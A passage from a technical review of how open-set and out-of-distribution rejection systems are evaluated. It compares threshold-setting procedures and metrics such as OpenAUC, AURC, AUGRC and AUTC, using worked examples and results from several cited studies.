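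The formula resembles a weighted mean of CCR and URR, but its second term measures how often the model labels "OOD" inputs correctly. A small blue cube, for example, has a correct label that the model should give. In this report's terms, these inputs are closer to covariate shift than to unknown classes. A model that refused all of them would score zero on the second term, whereas URR would give it 100%. Anyone comparing weighted ID and OOD scores across papers therefore has to check whether the second term rewards labelling or refusal.

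The weighted score didn't help in this study. The researchers measured how far each chosen model's test accuracy fell below the best that the same model reached during training. Choosing by ID accuracy alone left an average gap of 9.26 points. The paper reports that the weighted score increased the gap by 0.71 points, which would make it 9.97. It also reports a gap of 9.97 for choosing by OOD accuracy alone, which it calls the worst method. These figures would make the two methods tied, so at least one may be a mistake.

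A likely reason for the poor result is that the OOD validation set contained only one combination of properties per experiment, and high accuracy on one combination is weak evidence of high accuracy on the others. In some results on car images, the standard error of the average OOD validation accuracy was above ten points. Even if OOD accuracy gets only a tenth of the weight, an error of that size moves the score by a point, more than the difference in ID accuracy between many of the models.

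## Choosing the threshold at which the score is computed

CCR and URR both change with the threshold, so their mean depends on the threshold as well as the model. The dog-breed network in the first section had a harmonic mean of 0.683 when it rejected 90% of the unknown images, 0.483 at 99% and 0.143 at 99.9%.

Most published scores use one of five procedures to set the threshold.

| Procedure | Data it needs | What it controls |
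|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | None | Nothing directly |
| Quantile of known inputs | Held-out known inputs | Share of known inputs refused |
| Split-conformal quantile | Held-out known inputs that resemble future ones | The same share, with a guaranteed limit |
| Best composite on surrogate unknowns | Held-out known inputs and surrogate unknowns | The composite on those inputs |
| Oracle threshold | The labelled test set | The composite on the test set |

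Surrogate unknowns are unknown inputs that developers use to set the threshold and keep out of the test. An operator could follow any of the first four procedures before deployment, but not the fifth.

### Fixed rules

Methods for universal domain adaptation often come with a built-in threshold. Several methods in *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models* use entropy, −Σ *p* · ln *p*, summed over the class probabilities. Entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to ln *K*, when *K* classes share it equally. These methods reject an input if its entropy exceeds half the maximum, (ln *K*)/2.

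This limit equals the entropy of an equal split among √*K* classes. With nine trained classes, the system refuses any input whose probabilities are more spread out than an equal split among three classes. With 200, the limit corresponds to an equal split among about 14. The rule needs no data, but it doesn't ensure that the limit separates known inputs from unknown ones.

Deng and Jia applied this rule to the adaptation method DANCE and a "source-only" baseline that doesn't adapt. On VisDA, a test in which systems learn nine classes from computer-rendered images and then classify real photographs, the results depended heavily on the metric.

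| Underlying network | Method | H-score | Universal classification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Source-only | **30.33** | 24.59 |
| ResNet50 | DANCE | 2.78 | **44.13** |
| CLIP | Source-only | 69.85 | **63.46** |
| CLIP | DANCE | **71.90** | 57.78 |

The universal classification rate (UCR) is the area under the OSCR curve. It averages CCR evenly over all shares of unknown inputs accepted, from 0 to 1, so it doesn't use the built-in threshold. If the test has no unknown inputs, UCR is the closed-set accuracy.

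With ResNet50, a standard image network, DANCE has a much higher UCR but an H-score close to zero. The H-score is the harmonic mean of two rates and is never below the lower one, so one of DANCE's rates must have averaged below 3%. At its threshold, DANCE either accepted nearly all the unknown photographs or rejected nearly all the known ones that it could have labelled correctly.

The UCR shows that a much better threshold existed. If no threshold gave a harmonic mean above *h*, CCR could never exceed *h* · URR/(2 · URR − *h*), or 1 where that is lower. Adding up this limit over all values of URR gives a maximum area of

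*h* + (*h*²/2) · ln((2 − *h*)/*h*)

DANCE's UCR of 0.441 is the maximum for *h* = 0.347, so some threshold must give DANCE a harmonic mean of at least about 0.347, above the baseline's 0.303. The comparison is approximate because the published H-scores average known-class accuracy by class, while UCR averages by input. The baseline might also improve with a better threshold.

DANCE's training includes a loss that pushes the entropies of new inputs up or down, so a threshold that suits the baseline may not suit DANCE. With CLIP as the underlying network, DANCE has the higher H-score under the same rule, despite its lower UCR.

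A more extreme case in the same study involves the scale of the confidence values. Deng and Jia trained a classifier to imitate CLIP's outputs after dividing CLIP's logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and so gives the top class more of the probability. Suppose the logit for one of nine classes is 2 higher than each of the others. At a temperature of 1, the entropy is 1.77, above the limit of 1.10, so the system refuses the input. A temperature of 0.25 widens the gap to 8 and lowers the entropy to 0.02, so the system accepts the input with the same label.

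Over 16 groups of tasks, the classifier's average H-score was 0.1 with a temperature of 1 and 80.3 with a temperature fitted to data. Its average UCR rose only from 86.3 to 87.3. The classifier ranked and labelled inputs nearly as well without the fitted temperature, but it would have been useless if deployed with the fixed rule.

The researchers fitted the temperature without any real unknown inputs by splitting the source classes into two halves and treating one half as known and the other as unknown. Fitting the temperature keeps the rule fixed and adjusts the confidence values to suit it, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold.

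### Quantiles of known inputs

A common alternative is to set the threshold at the confidence value that 5% of held-out known inputs fall below, so that the system accepts the other 95%. This threshold adapts to the scale of each system's confidence, and choosing it requires no unknown inputs. However, it does not control URR, so two systems that both accept 95% of known inputs can refuse very different shares of unknown ones.

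Split-conformal calibration, which sets the threshold using inputs held out from training, adds a guarantee for finite samples. Suppose there are 19 such inputs and the threshold is their lowest confidence value. A future known input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined confidence ranking, so the chance that it ranks last and the system refuses it is 1/20, or 5%.

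With *M* calibration inputs and a target rate ε, the threshold is the *j*-th lowest confidence value, where *j* is ε(*M* + 1) rounded down. The chance of refusing a new known input is then at most *j*/(*M* + 1), which never exceeds ε. This bound requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but the confidence values don't have to be accurate probabilities.

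The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With a target of 5%, the actual refusal rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about two percentage points with 100 calibration inputs and about 0.7 with 1,000.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use this procedure for services built on large language models, such as a shop's assistant that should handle orders and returns but not medical questions. Their gate checks each request before the model generates an answer:

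1. At each layer of the language model, fit a linear classifier that separates in-domain requests from examples of unknown ones, using the model's internal activations.
2. Keep the layer with the highest AUROC on further examples.
3. Set the threshold by split-conformal calibration on separate in-domain requests, with a target of 5% refused.

The gate requires surrogate unknowns because its first two steps use them; only the third step uses in-domain data alone. The paper's bound is slightly looser, at ε + 1/(*M* + 1), or just under 6% with 100 calibration requests.

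Li and colleagues also tried other ways of computing the score at the chosen layer, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the in-domain average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. The next table compares this distance with the linear classifier on AUROC and the share of test inputs refused.

| In-domain inputs | Test inputs | Linear: AUROC | Linear: refused | Distance: AUROC | Distance: refused |
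|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation sentences | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases of the same intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
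| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

In the second row, the distance has a fairly good AUROC but the gate rejects nothing. This can happen if the unknown inputs are more unusual than most known ones, but less unusual than the most extreme 5% of known ones. For example, if known inputs have distances spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold is at 0.95. If every unknown input has a distance of 0.84, the AUROC is 0.84 and the gate accepts them all. A harmonic mean at that threshold would be zero.

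The fourth row is a more realistic test for a bank, and neither score does well. The linear classifier refuses unsupported requests about as rarely as it would refuse supported ones. In another experiment on the same banking dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.96 and refused 94% of unknown requests. The two experiments may differ in how closely the unknown requests in training resembled those in the test.

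The paraphrases keep the customer's original intent, so most banks would want to answer them. But a gate that used the distance score and was calibrated to refuse 5% of valid requests refused all 500 paraphrases. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails here because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they differ systematically from the calibration requests. An operator could run into this kind of covariate shift whenever customers change how they phrase things.

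Li and colleagues compared their conformal thresholds with ones tuned on a development set for the best balance of the two error rates. In four of five tests, the conformal gate refused every unknown input, while the tuned gate refused 93% to 95%. In those four tests, the tuned gate refused no known inputs and the conformal gate refused 1% to 9% of them. The sum of the two error rates was lower for the conformal gate in three of the five tests. The advantage of the conformal threshold is that it limits how often known inputs are refused, but it does not guarantee any level of URR.

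*SCOPE* also tests whether the gate refuses a stream of requests more often than in-domain traffic would explain. The test keeps a running total that starts at 1. With a baseline refusal rate of 5% and the paper's default settings, each refusal multiplies the total by 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. The stream passes if the total reaches 100. The total tends to grow once the gate refuses more than about 15% of requests. With the distance score, 76% of the streams of unsupported banking requests passed, although the gate refused only 18% of the requests. A pass is evidence that unfamiliar traffic is arriving, but the gate may still accept most of it.

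### Surrogate unknowns and Operational Open-Set Accuracy

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, make the choice of threshold part of the metric. They disagree with the view in *OpenAUC* that a good metric shouldn't depend on a threshold, since an engineer has to deploy one. Their Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA) starts from a weighted arithmetic mean:

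OSA(*t*) = α · CCR(*t*) + (1 − α) · URR(*t*)

The weight α depends on the application. In most of their experiments it is the share of known inputs in the set, so OSA is the share of all inputs handled correctly. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect validation images from the known classes and a set of surrogate unknowns.
2. Compute OSA at every confidence value that occurs in the combined set, and keep the threshold with the highest OSA.
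3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to a test set with different unknown images. The OSA there is the OOSA.

The small test in the first section shows how the choice of threshold can depend on the surrogates. The test has four known queries and two unknown ones, and thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 tie for the highest OSA, with four correct decisions out of six. Suppose those two unknown queries are surrogates, and the real unknown queries have confidences of 0.55 and 0.60. With the same known queries, the higher threshold still gets four decisions right, but the lower one accepts both real unknown queries and gets only three right.

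In their main experiment, Cruz and colleagues used two pretrained networks with 1,000 ImageNet classes. They set thresholds on 10,000 newly collected images of those classes and 9,800 surrogate unknowns that closely resemble the known images. They tested on five separate groups of 10,000 known images and seven collections of other unknown images. Every refusal method used the outputs of the same two networks, so the comparison isolates the quality of the refusals.

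The researchers' own method, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the length of the network's internal feature vector. They had found that unknown images tended to produce longer vectors, which can inflate the logits. PostMax then converts the result to a probability, using a distribution fitted to correctly labelled training images. It had the highest OOSA and AUROC on all seven collections with both networks. The table compares it with the softmax baseline for one of the networks, Hiera-H.

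| Unknown images | Prevalence in the test | OOSA: PostMax | OOSA: softmax | AUROC: PostMax | AUROC: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 34% | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| NINCO | 37% | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| iNaturalist | 50% | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Places | 50% | 0.785 | 0.754 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SUN | 50% | 0.795 | 0.758 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| OpenImage-O | 64% | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
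| 21K-P Easy | 83% | 0.818 | 0.740 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

PostMax leads by four to seven points in AUROC throughout. Its lead in OOSA ranges from 0.1 to 7.8 points and is generally larger where more of the test images are unknown. For each method, CCR is the same in every row because neither the threshold nor the known images change. Only URR and its weight vary. This suggests that PostMax's advantage at these thresholds comes mainly from rejecting more unknown images, which adds little to OOSA when most images are known.

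OOSA and AUROC can also rank methods differently. On Places, NNGuide, which compares each image with its nearest training images, has a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline (0.85 versus 0.83) but a lower OOSA (0.745 versus 0.754). This may be because the softmax baseline tends to give low confidence to known images it misclassifies. Refusing these images lowers AUROC but doesn't affect CCR, which counts them as failures anyway.

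The validation set has almost equal numbers of known and unknown images, so α is about 0.5 when the researchers choose the threshold. On 21K-P Easy, five of every six images are unknown and α is 0.17, so a threshold chosen for equal weights is probably too lenient. An operator who expects a similar mix should choose the threshold using the expected α rather than the validation set's α.

Cruz and colleagues report that PostMax's improvements in OOSA over the four other methods are statistically significant, with p-values below one in ten million. The tests compare results over the five groups of known images, so they show that the ranking doesn't depend on which known images were in the test. They don't cover the choice of surrogate unknowns. The researchers list this choice and the ratio of known to unknown inputs as the two main influences on the quality of the threshold.

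To study the effect of the surrogates, they replaced them with an easier set and also swapped the validation and test images of known classes. PostMax still led on six of seven collections but fell behind the softmax baseline on the hardest one. The researchers conclude that harder surrogates generally give better results, but their tables don't clearly support this. On the six collections that appear in both experiments, PostMax scored higher with the easier surrogates in 11 of 12 comparisons. The known test images had also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

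### Oracle thresholds and other leaks

An oracle threshold gives the highest score a system could reach on a particular test set. This score is a useful reference because the gap between it and the operational score shows how much a system loses through a badly placed threshold. It is too optimistic as a headline result, especially for systems whose best threshold varies a lot between test sets.

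Test data can influence the threshold in less obvious ways. To report CCR when a system accepts 1% of unknown inputs, researchers usually set the threshold using the unknown inputs in the test. The dog-breed figures at the start of this section are an example. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of the known inputs in the test is a milder leak, because with thousands of known inputs, a separate sample would give nearly the same threshold.

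A more serious leak occurs when researchers test one classifier against several collections of unknown images and set a new threshold for each. A deployed system uses one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, measured the effect on two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, for classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes.

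The study compared three thresholds. The first makes the two error rates equal on each test collection, which is a form of oracle. The second accepts 95% of known images. The third makes the error rates equal on a surrogate collection with 100 other classes. The table gives the results when the unknown images come from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The harmonic mean combines URR with the acceptance rate for known images, which replaces CCR because the study doesn't report it.

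| Threshold | ODIN: known refused | ODIN: unknown accepted | ODIN: harmonic mean | SNGP: known refused | SNGP: unknown accepted | SNGP: harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors on the test | 4.7% | 4.7% | **0.953** | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.916 |
| 95% of known images accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | **0.953** | 5.0% | 14.1% | 0.902 |
| Equal errors on surrogates | 19.6% | 0.5% | 0.890 | 16.2% | 3.2% | **0.898** |

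ODIN leads SNGP by five points with the 95% threshold but trails it by almost one with the surrogate threshold. The surrogate images closely resemble the known ones, so a threshold that balances the errors on the two sets rejects many known images. This lowers ODIN's score more than SNGP's.

The oracle threshold makes ODIN look far safer on photographs of house numbers than it would be in use. ODIN accepts 18.5% of these photographs when the threshold is set for that collection, but 50.9% when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold on known inputs or separate surrogate unknowns, and using it for every test collection.

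Descriptions of the procedure can also be misleading. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) state that they tuned the threshold of their out-of-scope query detector only on in-domain validation data, by searching for the value with the highest accuracy on known intents. But no threshold above zero could achieve higher accuracy than zero in such a search, because refusing known queries can't add correct answers.

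The experimental details in the same paper describe a different procedure. The validation set also contained 221 general-knowledge questions that belong to no intent, and the researchers chose a threshold of 0.7 because it best separated these questions from the known queries. This surrogate-unknown procedure is legitimate because the test uses other unknown queries, but it gives the system information that a method calibrated only on known queries wouldn't have. The questions also come from the same collection as some of the unknown examples used in training, so they may be easier to separate from known queries than the unknown queries in the test are.

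The validation and test sets also differ in their proportion of unknown queries. When a quarter of the intents in the 150-intent dataset are known, about 23% of the validation queries are unknown, compared with 80% of the test queries. A threshold chosen for overall accuracy on the validation set may therefore be a poor choice for the test set.

### Leaving room for error in the threshold

A system that performs well over a wide range of thresholds has an advantage when no one can place the threshold exactly. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose measuring this with the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). Each input gets an outlier score from 0 to 1, where higher values mean that the input is more likely to be unknown, and the system refuses inputs that score above the threshold. AUTC is the average of the areas under two error curves, which show the share of known inputs refused and the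 share of unknown inputs accepted at each threshold, so lower is better. A detector that gives every known input 0 and every unknown input 1 has an AUTC of 0.

In the paper's main example, one imaginary model has an AUROC of 99.0% and an AUTC of 27.1%, and another has 98.5% and 20.9%. The first is better by AUROC, but the second is better by AUTC because its scores for known and unknown inputs are further apart. Among nine further imaginary models, three have a perfect AUROC but AUTCs of 5.2%, 29.5% and 42.7%. All three can separate known from unknown inputs completely, but the one with the highest AUTC does so only within a narrow range of thresholds.

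AUTC has a simpler form than the curves suggest. A known input with an outlier score of 0.3 counts as an error at every threshold below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the area. An unknown input with a score of 0.8 counts as an error at every threshold above 0.8, so it contributes 0.2. Averaging over all inputs gives

AUTC = (1 + mean score of known inputs − mean score of unknown inputs)/2

The metric therefore depends only on the distance between the two averages. A large distance often allows some error in the threshold, but it doesn't guarantee low error rates. Suppose one detector gives every known input a score of 0.45 and every unknown input 0.55. It makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, and its AUTC is 0.45. Another gives 80% of known inputs a score of 0 and the rest a score of 1, and does the reverse for unknown inputs. It gets 20% of each group wrong at any threshold between 0 and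 1, yet its AUTC is better, at 0.20. In a similar example from the paper, a model with an AUROC of 95.5% has an AUTC of 18.8%, better than two of the three models with a perfect AUROC.

Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. Stretching the first detector's scores around 0.5 would move 0.45 and 0.55 close to 0 and 1 and bring its AUTC close to 0, without changing how it ranks inputs. A threshold set from a quantile or surrogate unknowns would move with the scores, so CCR and URR would stay the same. The improvement in AUTC would matter only to someone using a fixed threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that weighting the two areas equally may not reflect how much each error matters.

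On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, 26.4% to 33.6%. But when the threshold changes from the 95% rule to the surrogate rule, the share of unknown images accepted falls by 11 points for SNGP and by only four for ODIN, while the share of known images refused rises by 11 points for SNGP and 15 for ODIN. The lower AUTC thus didn't mean that both error rates were more stable. The researchers recommend reporting AUTC together with the error rates at a fixed threshold, which also lets an operator check how the system would behave at a usable threshold.

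## Scores that cover all thresholds

To compare methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, researchers can calculate CCR and URR at every threshold and summarize the curve in a single score. This score doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but it includes results at thresholds that no operator would use.

### The OSCR curve and OpenAUC

The OSCR (open-set classification rate) curve plots CCR against the share of unknown inputs accepted. The system accepts every input at the right-hand end of the curve, so the CCR there is the closed-set accuracy. The area under the curve is the average CCR over all shares of unknown inputs accepted, which is the universal classification rate from the previous section.

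Suppose a test has three known inputs and two unknown ones. The classifier labels two of the known inputs correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and mislabels the third with a confidence of 0.8. The unknown inputs have confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. If the threshold is just above 0.7, the system accepts neither unknown input and CCR is 1/3. If it is just above 0.3, the system accepts one of the two and CCR is 2/3. The area is the average of these two CCR values, 0.5.

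*OpenAUC* shows that this area equals a probability, and names the metric after itself:

OpenAUC = P(a random known input has the right label and higher confidence than a random unknown one)

The test has six pairs of known and unknown inputs. The known input at 0.9 scores above both unknown inputs, and the one at 0.6 scores above one of them, so OpenAUC is 3/6, or 0.50. AUROC also counts the two pairs in which the mislabelled input scores higher, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. Closed-set accuracy is 2/3, and multiplying it by AUROC gives 0.56.

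Now suppose a new version of the classifier makes the same mistake with a confidence of only 0.2.

| Confidence in the wrong label | OpenAUC | AUROC | Accuracy × AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The product falls by 22 points even though the classifier has become safer, so it scores a confident mistake higher than a hesitant one. OpenAUC avoids this because it equals closed-set accuracy multiplied by an AUROC that excludes misclassified known inputs. In this example, OpenAUC is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

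OpenAUC is no higher for the new version either. At a threshold of 0.5, the old version gives a wrong answer to a known input, while the new one rejects the input. Most operators would prefer the rejection, but a score has to count wrong answers on accepted inputs to show this improvement.

The pairwise formula also makes the metric usable as a training target. *OpenAUC* trains networks to maximize a smooth version of it, using blends of two known classes in place of unknown inputs. Removing the condition that the known input must have the right label lowered OpenAUC on all six image benchmarks, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. On some benchmarks, the drop was small compared with the variation between runs.

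### Where AUROC and the OSCR curve disagree

The dog-breed test of Bisgin and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. The next table covers one network that the researchers trained with other four-legged animals as examples of what to refuse, then combined with five ways of computing confidence. OpenMax lowers the class probabilities of inputs whose internal features lie far from the class average, EVM compares distances between classes, and PROSER fine-tunes the network with extra outputs for unknown inputs.

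| Confidence | AUROC | CCR, 0.1% of unknowns accepted | CCR, 1% accepted | CCR, 10% accepted | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 0.966 | 0.170 | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.684 |
| Largest logit | **0.979** | 0.211 | 0.496 | 0.673 | 0.684 |
| OpenMax | 0.954 | **0.362** | **0.586** | 0.672 | 0.689 |
| EVM | 0.919 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.604 | 0.679 |
| PROSER | 0.959 | 0.339 | 0.493 | **0.687** | **0.701** |

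The largest logit has the highest AUROC but isn't the best choice at any of the four operating points. OpenMax has the second-lowest AUROC, but its CCR is nine points higher than the largest logit's when the system accepts 1% of unknown images.

On a harder test, where known and unknown classes resemble each other, using the largest logit instead of the softmax baseline again raised AUROC, from 0.801 to 0.836 with an ordinary network. However, CCR at the threshold that accepts 10% of unknowns fell from 0.540 to 0.519.

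The area under the OSCR curve would not have solved this problem, because only a hundredth of the horizontal axis lies below a false positive rate of 1%. A method that leads by ten points of CCR throughout that range gains only a tenth of a point in area. For this reason researchers usually draw the axis on a logarithmic scale, but they compute the area on a linear one.

Bisgin and colleagues reject the area under the curve altogether. An engineer needs a threshold, usually chosen by deciding what share of unknowns is tolerable to accept, and the area doesn't provide one. The curves also end at different places, because some methods give so many unknown images the maximum confidence that no threshold can separate them. In the dog-breed test, the researchers found no threshold at which PROSER, applied to an ordinary network, accepted as few as 1% of the unknown images.

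Someone who computes the area anyway must decide how to treat the missing part. If 40% of known images have the right label and maximum confidence, and 5% of unknown images also have maximum confidence, then 2% of all pairs of a known and an unknown image are ties. The formula in *OpenAUC* counts each tie as zero. Drawing a straight line across the gap counts each tie as one half, which adds one percentage point to the area. That can be more than the difference between two methods, so anyone who reports an area should state which convention they used.

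To choose settings automatically, Bisgin and colleagues instead add up CCR at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of unknowns accepted, counting a missing value as zero. For the table above, the sum is 2.31 for OpenMax, 2.22 for PROSER and 2.06 for the largest logit. This score gives each tenfold step the same weight, so low acceptance rates matter much more than they do in the area under the curve. Someone still has to choose the four points, and a method that can't reach 0.1% loses credit even if the operator would never use that rate.

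### Selective risk and coverage

Another family of scores comes from selective classification, where a system may refuse inputs that it would probably get wrong. A failure is any input for which the predicted label is wrong. All unknown inputs are failures, along with the known inputs that the classifier mislabels. Two quantities describe each threshold:

- Coverage: accepted inputs divided by all inputs.
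- Selective risk: accepted failures divided by accepted inputs.

AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, so lower is better. In the small test, the five inputs, ordered from most to least confident, are right, wrong, unknown, right, and unknown. The table also includes generalized risk, which is the number of accepted failures divided by the total number of inputs.

| Inputs accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
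|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Generalized risk | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Averaging selective risk over the five steps gives an AURC of 0.453. When confidence in the wrong label drops from 0.8 to 0.2, AURC improves to 0.387, while OpenAUC stays the same and the product of accuracy and AUROC gets worse.

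Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend AURC as the main metric for any method meant to catch a classifier's errors. They point out that the AUROC for separating correct predictions from failures can rise when a training method makes the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to detect. AURC includes the classifier's accuracy, so the added mistakes worsen the score. In their large comparison of confidence scores, the softmax baseline did best overall.

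The researchers make an exception for tests with new classes and remove the mislabelled known inputs, because penalizing a method for missing them would draw attention away from the new classes. In the small test, removing the mislabelled input gives an AURC of 0.333 whatever its confidence. Under this protocol AURC, like OpenAUC, doesn't depend on how confident a method's mistakes on known inputs are, and readers can't compare AURC values with those from a test that keeps the mistakes.

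### The objection to AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is the wrong quantity to average across thresholds. Selective risk is the chance of error on an input the system has already accepted, which is useful at one chosen threshold. Averaging it gives too much weight to the most confident failures, because at low coverage a single failure is a large share of the few accepted inputs.

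In a test with *N* inputs, a failure at position *t* in the confidence ranking adds (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)/*N* to AURC. With 1,000 inputs, a failure in first place adds about 11 times as much as one in 500th place. The researchers propose averaging generalized risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC). The failure in first place adds only about twice as much to AUGRC as the one in 500th place.

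Three invented systems with ten inputs each show the effect. AUROC for failures is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly labelled input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

| Positions of the failures | Share labelled correctly | AUROC for failures | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.110 |
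| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.180 |

The top two systems are equally accurate and rank failures equally well, yet one has twice the AURC of the other. The bottom system is less accurate than the top one and ranks failures less well, but it has a better AURC. AUGRC ranks the three systems in the expected order.

Real data can produce the same reversal. On a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that one of two methods had the better AURC despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking. The highest-confidence failures were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, so AURC may be especially sensitive to labelling errors.

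In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. The rankings under each metric were fairly stable over 500 random resamples of the test data, which suggests that the switch in metric, rather than chance, caused the changes. This shows that the choice of metric matters, but not that AUGRC is the better choice. The case for AUGRC depends on the argument about what an average should measure.

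Whether that argument holds depends on the application. A laboratory that automates only its most confident 5% of cases has good reason to care more about errors at the top of the ranking. Traub and colleagues would advise it to report selective risk at its own threshold, but they recommend AUGRC for comparing methods in general.

In a large test, AUGRC has a simple form. If *q* is the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly, then

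AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for failures) · *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2

By this formula, improving either the classifier or the ranking while the other stays fixed improves AUGRC. A difficulty with mixed data is that AUGRC also depends on π, the prevalence of unknown inputs. Unknown inputs can't have a correct label, so *q* equals the closed-set accuracy times 1 − π. With a closed-set accuracy of 0.85, even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of 0.028 at 10% prevalence and 0.165 at 50%. AURC also depends on prevalence, but OpenAUC does not, because it compares one known input with one unknown input at a time.

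### Mean outlier-aware accuracy

Outlier-aware accuracy is the share of good decisions at a given threshold, and mean outlier-aware accuracy averages this share over thresholds. A decision is good if the system accepts an input and labels it correctly, or refuses an input that it would have labelled wrongly. This matches Averly and Chao's view that the system should refuse its own mistakes as well as unknown inputs.

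The average depends on how the thresholds are spaced. If they are evenly spaced in confidence, rescaling the confidence values changes the score, as with the Area Under the Threshold Curve. If each step instead refuses the same number of inputs, the average works out as

½ + (2 · AUROC for failures − 1) · *q*(1 − *q*)

The last factor is largest when the classifier labels half of the inputs correctly. Suppose two classifiers are tested only on known inputs and both have an AUROC for failures of 0.9. The one with 95% accuracy scores 0.538, and the one with 80% accuracy scores 0.628. The less accurate classifier scores higher because the average includes many thresholds at which refusing inputs doesn't help the more accurate one. Scores that use this spacing are therefore comparable only between systems that share the same classifier. Traub and colleagues identify a similar fault in F1-AUC,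 another average over thresholds, which falls as accuracy rises above about 56%.

### Separate thresholds for novelty and likely error

The scores so far all use one confidence value per input, although the extension of Chow's rule to unknown inputs treats novelty and likely error separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input two values, one for how familiar it looks and one for how likely its predicted label is to be right. The system answers only if both values reach their thresholds.

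Their score DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the pooled open-set F-score at the best pair of thresholds. Precision is again the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is CCR:

DS-F1 = the highest value of 2 · precision · CCR / (precision + CCR) over all pairs of thresholds

DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. Coverage means the share of known inputs that are accepted, and selective risk again counts both mislabelled known inputs and unknown ones. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest risk at each coverage level and computes the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve.

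Both scores use oracle thresholds. DS-F1 uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds, and DS-AURC does this at every coverage level.

Li and colleagues motivate the scores by comparing two versions of a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. One version used the standard cross-entropy loss (CE), and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. CutMix had slightly higher closed-set accuracy (77.8% compared with 77.3%) and was better at recognizing handwritten digits as unknown with a novelty score called KLM. But CE was better at ranking its mistakes below its correct predictions, with a lower AURC on known inputs (0.062 compared with 0.069). CE scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

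The conclusion depends on the novelty score. The next table shows averages over four collections of unknown images that differ greatly from the known ones: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

| Novelty score | DS-F1: CE | DS-F1: CutMix | DS-AURC: CE | DS-AURC: CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | **57.1%** | 55.9% | **0.351** | 0.391 |
| OpenMax | 57.1% | **60.8%** | 0.366 | **0.350** |
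| KNN (distance to training images) | 58.3% | **59.8%** | 0.335 | **0.312** |

With OpenMax or KNN, CutMix wins on both scores. DS-F1 can show which combination of network and novelty score works better on a test, but not that one way of training is better in general.

### What the second threshold adds

Li and colleagues tested 18 confidence scores on the OpenOOD benchmark, pairing each with softmax confidence. "Near" unknowns resemble the known images and "far" ones don't. For each test and metric, the table compares softmax alone with the best pairing.

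| Known and unknown images | F1: softmax | DS-F1: best pair | AURC: softmax | DS-AURC: best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.4% | 67.7% | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.0% | 59.2% | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, near | 70.6% | 70.7% | 0.241 | 0.226 |
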